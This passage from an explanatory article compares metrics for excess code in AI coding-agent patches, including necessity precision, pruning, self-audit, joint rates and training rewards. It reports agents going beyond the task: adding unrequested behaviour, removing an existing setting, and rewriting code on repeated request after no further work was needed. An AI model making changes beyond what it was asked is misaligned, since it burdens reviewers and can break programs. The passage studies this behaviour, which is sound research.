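A size ratio also depends on how the benchmark was built. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compared the successful patches of a single agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, with the reference patches of five benchmarks. The agent's patches were typically larger than the reference on FeatBench, smaller on FeatureBench and about equal on the other three. FeatureBench creates its tasks by deleting existing code. A third of the lines in its reference patches are comments and documentation, which an agent doesn't need to restore to pass.

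Size is therefore reasonable evidence of how much a reviewer has to read, but poor evidence of which code is unnecessary. Goel and colleagues checked this by looking for code units outside every function that the developers had changed. When one such unit was paired with a unit from inside those functions, the removal check gave the outside unit the worse grade about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. Picking the larger unit did no better than guessing, at 48%. But only 43% of the units that failed the removal check were outside those functions, so the check does more than find edits in the wrong place.

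Luo and colleagues also report that systems whose prompts explicitly ask for small patches produced patches as large as those from systems with no such request. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, cut excess in all 50 of their settings by asking models to keep the original code. Their result is better evidence of whether such prompts work, at least for small bugs in short functions, because they changed only the prompt. The 28 leaderboard systems also differ in their models, tools and workflows, and developers may have added the request because their system's patches were already too large.

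### Necessity and the pass rate

Two models that solve about the same number of tasks can leave very different amounts of unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, with the task tests as the oracle:

| Model | Tasks solved | Necessity precision of code | Unneeded code units per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.922 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | 1.23 |

Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between the share of tasks solved and necessity precision was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. (A rank correlation runs from −1, when the two rankings are exactly reversed, to 1, when they are identical.) On DeepSWE it was −0.59, so the models that solved more tasks tended to have more unneeded code. The correlation weakened only slightly, to −0.52, when Goel and colleagues adjusted for each model having solved a different set of tasks.

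The DeepSWE result has at least two possible explanations. Stronger models may add more than the task requires, or they may implement the requested feature more thoroughly than the tests check. This oracle can't distinguish between the two, and the researchers didn't use their stronger oracle on DeepSWE.

The agent program around the model mattered much less than the model. When three of the models ran in Claude Code instead of Copilot CLI on SWE-bench Verified, their scores changed by at most 0.016 on the tasks they solved in both.

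### Removing the excess automatically

The removal check can also clean up a patch before anyone reviews it. In daily use there is no benchmark suite to rerun, so the cleanup has to rely on the project's existing tests, tests the agent wrote, or the model's own judgement.

Goel and colleagues tried all of these on SWE-bench Verified. In the *self-audit*, a model receives the issue and the finished patch, has to justify every block of changes, and drops those it can't justify. Usually this was the model that wrote the patch. In *pruning*, a program undoes one code unit after another and leaves it out if the available tests still pass. They judged the results with the stronger oracle. Precision is the share of removed units that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded units that the method removed:

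| Method | Precision | Recall | Patches that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
| Removing only what the audit and both sets of tests reject | 67.7% | 27.1% | 98.3% |

Pruning with both sets of tests found about two-thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Most of these mistakes involved behaviour that none of the available tests checked.

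The 89.1% also makes pruning look safer than it is. The program never removes a patch's last code unit, so 1,468 of the 2,495 patches in the experiment could not change. The roughly 270 failures must all come from the other 1,027, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could have altered. Pruning also needs a test command from the agent's run that works on its own and passes reliably, which most patches lacked.

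The self-audit is safer, but it dropped something from only 1,540 of 6,345 patches. It did tend to drop the right units. Among those the task tests didn't need, it dropped 40.5% of the ones that added behaviour the developers had left out, but only 14.7% of the ones whose behaviour the developers' version shared. A developer who reviews every patch anyway could use the audit to flag suspicious changes rather than delete them.

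*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from pruning. Its program uses the record of the agent's work to decide what to remove first. It tries undoing everything the agent wrote between two test runs, then all the changes to one file, and finally single edits. In one case, an agent had changed 21 lines to fix a memory leak in the Linux kernel. The program cut the patch to three lines, the same three the developers had changed.

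Across four agents, the program removed 17.9% to 32.9% of the lines in patches for kernel bugs. Removing one edit can make another removable, so the program can repeat its passes until it finds nothing more to remove. Mathai and colleagues compared a single pass with repeated passes in one setting, and the two gave the same patch 96.4% of the time.

On SWE-bench Verified, the program removed 20.0% of the changed lines in existing files, and 327 of 330 patches still passed. That success rate is much higher than in the Microsoft study, but the final check was also weaker because it ran only the fail-to-pass tests and not the pass-to-pass ones. The program also left 237 of the 327 patches unchanged.

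The two studies also differ on where the excess comes from. Mathai and colleagues attribute it to the agent's search, which leaves failed attempts and temporary changes in the patch. In the Microsoft study, only 154 of 3,987 unneeded code units (about 4%) came from steps where the agent was exploring or debugging, while 83% came from steps where it was writing its fix.

Part of the disagreement may be about labels. If an agent tries a fix, sees it fail and adds another without undoing the first, the leftover code could be labelled as a remnant of the search or as part of the fix. The agents also differ. The SWE-bench patches in *TRIM* came from SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and abandoned reproduction scripts made up half of the lines the program removed. Such scripts almost never survived in the newer Copilot CLI patches. A tool that deletes temporary files would have helped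 the older agent a lot but would do little for the newer ones.

Stopping the agent earlier doesn't reduce excess code much either. When the agent had kept editing a patch after its own tests first passed, Goel and colleagues restored the patch to its state at that first pass. Necessity precision rose only from 0.700 to 0.710, because most of the unneeded code was already there.

An agent asked to shorten a patch can also fail, and how often it does depends on what it is given. Mathai and colleagues gave an agent using Gemini 3 Flash the finished patch, the record of the work, or both. With only the patch, 3.8% to 6.8% of attempts were invalid, for instance because the bug came back or the patch got longer. With only the record, 25.5% to 44.9% were invalid.

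Removing parts of a patch can't simplify a clumsy solution. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters to rewrite patches more concisely. In one case, it replaced four nearly identical `if` blocks with a loop. Across four agent systems, it reduced the average patch size from 242% above the developers' patches to 4% above.

The trained model's rewrites broke 19 to 28 working patches per system and repaired 23 to 43 failing ones, so the number of solved tasks changed by between −4 and +24. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same rewriting with only a prompt, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks. With the trained model, each system solved 23 to 42 more tasks if it kept a rewritten patch only when it passed the tests and otherwise went back to the original. But those were the benchmark's own tests, so a developer with less thorough tests should expect a smaller gain and some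 broken patches that the tests don't catch.

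## Judging correctness and excess together

ExcessCode and excess edit distance are averaged over passing completions only, so a model that rarely passes can look very precise. Cassano and colleagues found that the small model StarCoderBase-1b had a pass@1 of 5.48% with lazy instructions but a perfect ExcessCode of 0.00, against 0.14 for GPT-4. That average covers 115 passing edits out of 2,100, which could come from as few as six problems. With descriptive instructions, the same model had a pass@1 of 4.90% and an ExcessCode of 0.99, worse than most models in the study.

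A model's excess score can improve because more of its edits fail. Suppose the hidden suite in the running example gains a third test, which checks that `average((2, 4))` gives 3. The six copies of completion B now fail because their unrequested type check rejects tuples. The same 20 completions now give a pass@1 of 0.50, down from 0.80. ExcessCode drops from 9.4% to 0 because the failed completions no longer count toward its average.

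### Comparing models on the same problems

Differences in which problems two models solve can reverse their order. Suppose a benchmark has five easy problems and five hard ones, and each model makes one attempt at each:

| | Excess on the easy problems | Excess on the hard problems | Average over passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | Fails all five | 10% |
| Model Y | 5% | 25% | 15% |

X has a lower average excess, but on the five problems both models solve, Y has half as much excess as X. Y's average is higher only because it includes harder problems that X couldn't solve.

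When Zhu and colleagues compare a model with and without extended reasoning, they use only the tasks that both versions repaired. Shayanfar and colleagues compare three Claude models without this restriction. Among successful runs, the share that changed about as many files as the reference patch rose from 17% for Haiku 4.5 to 54% for Opus 4.6. They point out that each model solved a different set of tasks, so these figures can't show that larger models keep closer to the necessary scope.

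A comparison on shared problems is incomplete too, because it ignores Y's 25% on the hard problems, which matters to anyone who would use Y for such work. With many models, the shared problems may also be few and easy. Comparing two models at a time keeps more of the data.

### Two columns, a plot or a weighted sum

Cassano and colleagues print pass@1 and ExcessCode in adjacent columns and leave the reader to weigh them. When one model leads on both scores, no weighing is needed, and a plot of one score against the other makes such cases easy to find. In the Zhu study, the standard prompt produced 50 pairs of scores. Only two of the 50 settings are not beaten on both scores by some other setting:

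| Setting | pass@1 | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning | 0.918 | 0.070 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning | 0.912 | 0.060 |

The two settings differ by about two tasks out of 400. Each of the other 48 settings is worse than at least one of them on both pass@1 and excess code. The plot still has the selection problem because its excess axis covers only the repairs that passed.

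If each of two models leads on one score, the winner under a weighted sum may depend on the weight. The model in the running example has a pass@1 of 0.80 and an ExcessCode of 0.094 (as a fraction). The second model compared with it earlier (12 copies of A, 2 of C and 6 of D) has a pass@1 of 0.70 and an ExcessCode of 0. If we subtract ExcessCode once from pass@1, the first model wins by 0.706 to 0.700. If we subtract it twice, the first model loses by 0.613 to 0.700.

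### The joint rate

The *joint rate* is the share of all completions that pass the tests and stay within a stated limit on excess code. Failed completions count in the denominator, so a model can't improve its score by failing.

*QiMeng-PRepair* measures correctness and edit size together with a metric called fix_p@k. A completion counts if it passes and its edit is at most p times as large as the reference edit, measured in lines inserted, deleted or replaced. The metric then applies the pass@k formula to the number of completions that count.

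In the running example, the reference edit A changes two lines. B adds four lines, and C replaces three lines and deletes one, so both change four. With p = 1, only the eight copies of A count, and the joint rate is 0.40, half the pass@1 of 0.80. With p = 2, B and C count too, and the joint rate equals pass@1. A limit based on ExcessCode gives yet another result, because C has no unrun lines:

| Limit on excess | First model | Second model |
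|---|---|---|
| None (pass@1) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| At most twice the size of A | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| No unrun changed lines | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| No larger than A | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The second model scores higher under both strict limits and lower under the others, so using the joint rate still requires a judgement about how much excess is acceptable. Readers can check a limit against their own needs more easily than a weight. The joint rate also behaves sensibly when the tests improve. After the tuple test makes B fail, the first model's joint rate with no unrun changed lines is still 0.50, because B had already been excluded.

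How much the limit matters in practice depends on how a model's edits are distributed. Zhu and colleagues sorted 10,000 repairs from five leading models by excess edit distance. Of these, 8,195 passed. Their counts give the following joint rates:

| Limit on excess edit distance | Repairs that pass within it | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,644 | 0.264 |
| 0.1 | 4,076 | 0.408 |
| 0.3 | 6,159 | 0.616 |
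| None | 8,195 | 0.820 |

Less than a third of the passing repairs were as small as the known one. The same data can help in choosing a limit on excess, because GPT-5.5 labelled every passing repair for signs of over-editing. Of the repairs with an excess of 0 or below, 98.3% showed no signs. Of those with an excess between 0 and 0.1, 35% showed at least one, and about 18% changed what the function returned or did. So even a limit of 0.1 accepts a fair number of edits that a careful reviewer would want to see.

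A limit of 0 has the opposite fault, since it rejects any valid fix that is longer than the reference. Relative limits like p can also be coarse. If the reference changes one line, p = 1 and p = 1.5 both allow only one changed line, which is probably why the two give similar scores on the Python tasks in *QiMeng-PRepair*. If the reference changes 40 lines, p = 1.5 allows 20 more than the reference.

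The ranking of real models can also depend on p. When asked for minimal changes on HumanEvalFix, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than GPT-4 at p = 1 (63.8% to 62.6%) but lower at p = 2 (71.7% to 72.4%). These gaps are too small to mean much on 164 problems, and they are a good reason to publish the rate at several limits. Pass@1 should be published with it, because a low joint rate can come from failures or from oversized edits, which need different remedies.

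### A test case: training for small edits

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows how misleading an excess score can be without the pass rate. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to repair programs with deliberately inserted bugs, then tested it on the bug types it had seen and on 20 new ones. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates known minimal repairs, and another by reinforcement learning, in which it tries many repairs and a formula rewards the better ones.

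| Training method | Familiar bugs: pass@1 | Familiar bugs: excess | New bugs: pass@1 | New bugs: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.932 | 0.002 | 0.458 | −0.008 |
| Reinforcement | 0.802 | 0.046 | 0.782 | 0.050 |

On new kinds of bug, the supervised model has the better excess score, which is slightly negative because 21.3% of its correct repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference. But the model repaired fewer than half of the programs. It had apparently learned to undo particular kinds of damage rather than to make careful repairs. Its score on a general programming benchmark also fell from 32.6% to 17.7%, while the other model scored 33.2%.

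Subtracting a multiple of excess from pass@1 favours the supervised model only if the multiple is above 5.6. The joint rate also favours the reinforcement-learned model over most of the range of excess limits. The supervised model can't score above 0.458 at any limit. The reinforcement-learned model's average excess is 0.050, so if we ignore the few repairs with negative excess, at most 40% of its passing repairs can exceed 0.125. At that limit, its joint rate must be at least 0.469. For much stricter limits, the averages don't determine which model scores higher, and we would need data on the individual repairs.

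### Rewards that rank a pass below a failure

A training reward also has to combine correctness and excess, since it gives each repair a single number. Zhu and colleagues used

```
reward = 0.1 − excess    if the repair passes
reward = −0.2            if it fails
```

where excess is the excess edit distance. A passing repair with an excess of 0.3 gets −0.2, the same as a failure, and anything larger ranks below a failure. Earlier, the repair that replaced the body of the broken `average` function with a call to `sum` had an excess of 0.611. Its reward would be −0.511, so returning the broken code unchanged would earn more.

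If a model passes a share p of the time with an average excess of e, its average reward is

```
p · (0.1 − e) − 0.2 · (1 − p)  =  p · (0.3 − e) − 0.2
```

For new bugs, this gives −0.059 for the supervised model and −0.005 for the other, so the formula ranks them sensibly. But it would be a strange score for comparing models in general. GPT-5.4 with reasoning repaired 72.3% of the programs in the main evaluation with an average excess of 0.395, so its average reward would be −0.268, lower than the −0.2 that a model would get for failing every task.

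The formula did no visible harm in training, where it only had to rank 16 attempts at the same program against each other and every bug had a tiny known repair. The model trained with it passed 78.2% of the time, compared with 73.5% for one trained on correctness alone. On tasks where good solutions vary in length, the same formula could train a model to favor short incorrect solutions over long correct ones.

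Two other training methods largely avoid this. In its best setting, *QiMeng-PRepair* gives a failed attempt a reward of 0 and a passing one at least 0.95. The deduction depends on how large the edit is compared with the model's other correct attempts, and applies only when at least 80% of the attempts at that program pass. On HumanEvalFix, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a pass@1 of 91.2% and a joint rate of 81.6% at p = 1. With a reward for correctness alone, it scored 89.8% and 47.4%. With a deduction five times as large, both scores were lower than in the best setting, at 88.8% and 77.9%.

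The second method, from Zhan and colleagues, replaces edit size with a measure of which edits were needed. Two-thirds of the reward depends on passing, and one-third on a combination of edit-level precision and bug-level recall. Each part is first rescaled to have the same average and spread within a group of G attempts. After rescaling, a pass and a failure differ by at least 2 on the first part, while any two attempts differ by at most √(2G) on the second. With a weight λ on the second part, every pass therefore outranks every failure if

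```
(1 − λ) · 2 > λ · √(2G),   or   λ < 2 / (2 + √(2G))
```

For groups of six, the bound is 0.37, just above the one-third they used.

Zhan and colleagues also tested the reward from *QiMeng-PRepair* on newer Qwen models. Compared with training on correctness alone, it lowered the pass rate by 1.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points for the 9-billion one, but raised it by one point for the 27-billion one. Their own reward changed the pass rate by +0.2, −1.4 and +3.0 points respectively, and cut the smallest model's average edit from 13.8 lines to 3.0. Multiplying the pass result by precision, so that every failure gets 0, gave a slightly lower pass rate and precision than their weighted sum.

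Training on correctness alone can also make edits larger. In one run by Zhan and colleagues, the average edit grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines after the pass rate had begun to level off. Models trained mainly to pass tests may over-edit partly for this reason.

### Whether less is better

All of these combinations penalize extra code. The most practical reason to do so is review time, since someone has to read every changed line before accepting it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that coding agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub in June 2026. Some projects have responded by limiting who can submit changes. Ladybird, a web browser, accepts them only from its maintainers.

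Extra code can also change what a program does. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task to add a new option for writing tables in the astronomy library Astropy. An agent working alone solved it with a 24-line patch. When other agents reviewed the plan, one asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting, and its 32-line patch failed the hidden tests. One case can't show how often this happens, and a better-written `read()` might have passed. But a good reviewer might well ask the same question, which suggests why unrequested changes are hard to prevent.

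Length alone is a poor guide to such harm. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) used two language models to explain why successful patches were longer than the human ones. Their explanations included wordy code, such as needless intermediate variables, in about 60% of cases, and changes beyond the task in 50% to 65%. Wordy code takes longer to read but doesn't necessarily change behaviour. In *PAFT* (2026), a paper on training models to preserve existing code, three annotators chose between pairs of plausible patches. Measures of edit locality and preserved context matched their choices much better than size alone did.

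The counterargument is that nobody has established the right amount of code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* treats the share of changes that the tests don't need as an upper bound on true excess, because some of those changes may serve the developer's intent. Reviewers may also welcome the tests that agents add. Shayanfar and colleagues argue that a reference patch is "a comparison point, not a prescribed patch size". An extra file may hold necessary integration work, and a long, explicit solution may be easier to follow than a short, dense one. A small patch can also be a warning sign, since failed runs in Shayanfar and colleagues' data were generally more likely than successful ones to change less than the reference did.

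Excess is harder to judge when instructions are vague. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a paper on agents that keep rewriting code when asked to improve it, cites earlier research which found that models do better when told exactly what to change and struggle to infer it from a general request. An instruction like "clean this up" doesn't specify when to stop, so it doesn't define a minimal edit. The paper still counts edits as excess when agents make them on repeated request after the code no longer needs work.

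Neither side is convincing as a general rule. B's type check would break a program that passes tuples to `average`, but the developer may have wanted the check if `average` receives unchecked data from outside.

One solution is to state the allowed changes before the model starts. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, tried this on 40 tasks from a company's codebase. For each task, an automated system proposed which files the agent could edit, which it should only read, which it had to change and which it had to leave alone. A regression test could be on the required list even if the request never mentioned it. The same agent did every task with and without this list:

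| | Request only | Request and list |
|---|---|---|
| Edits outside the expected scope | 56 | 22 |
| Expected edits left out | 62 | 34 |
| Tasks with all required tests | 11 | 26 |
| Fully acceptable patches | 9 | 18 |

The agent made fewer needless edits and missed fewer necessary ones, which an instruction to keep the patch small might not have achieved. Part of the gain probably came from the agent using the list to decide where to look, but extra edits still fell from 29 to 9 on the 21 tasks where both versions edited at least one file in common. The study is small, with one codebase and one run per condition, and the researchers judged the patches by review rather than by running the full test suite. The list works on whole files, so it would not settle whether B's type check belongs inside `average`.

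### What a report should state

A reader can interpret the two scores only if the report says how each was calculated and which completions it covers. For the running example, a minimal report would look like this:

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Instruction, including any request to keep the code | "Return 0 for an empty list."; no such request |
| pass@1, with counts | 0.80 (16 of 20 completions, one problem) |
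| Excess measure and unit | ExcessCode: unrun changed lines as a percentage of all changed lines |
| Excess score and what it covers | 9.4%, over the 16 passing completions |
| Joint rate at several limits | 0.40 at the size of the reference edit, 0.80 at twice that size |
| Reference edit | A, written by hand; a shorter solution exists |

A report on a full benchmark should also give the number of problems used to compute each excess average, the sampling settings and the standard errors. If it ranks models by excess, it should repeat each pairwise comparison using only the problems both models solved. It should say whether comments, documentation and added tests count as excess, because this choice alone can change the result. For a coverage-based measure, it should state how much of the reference code the tests run.

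For coding agents, Shayanfar and colleagues recommend recording the model, the surrounding software, the instructions, the tools and limits, and the final patch and outcome of every attempt. They also recommend separating runs that never started or finished from runs that failed the tests. Publishing the patches is the most useful of these steps, because a reader who would accept B's type check or reject C's rewrite can then recalculate the joint rate with a different limit.
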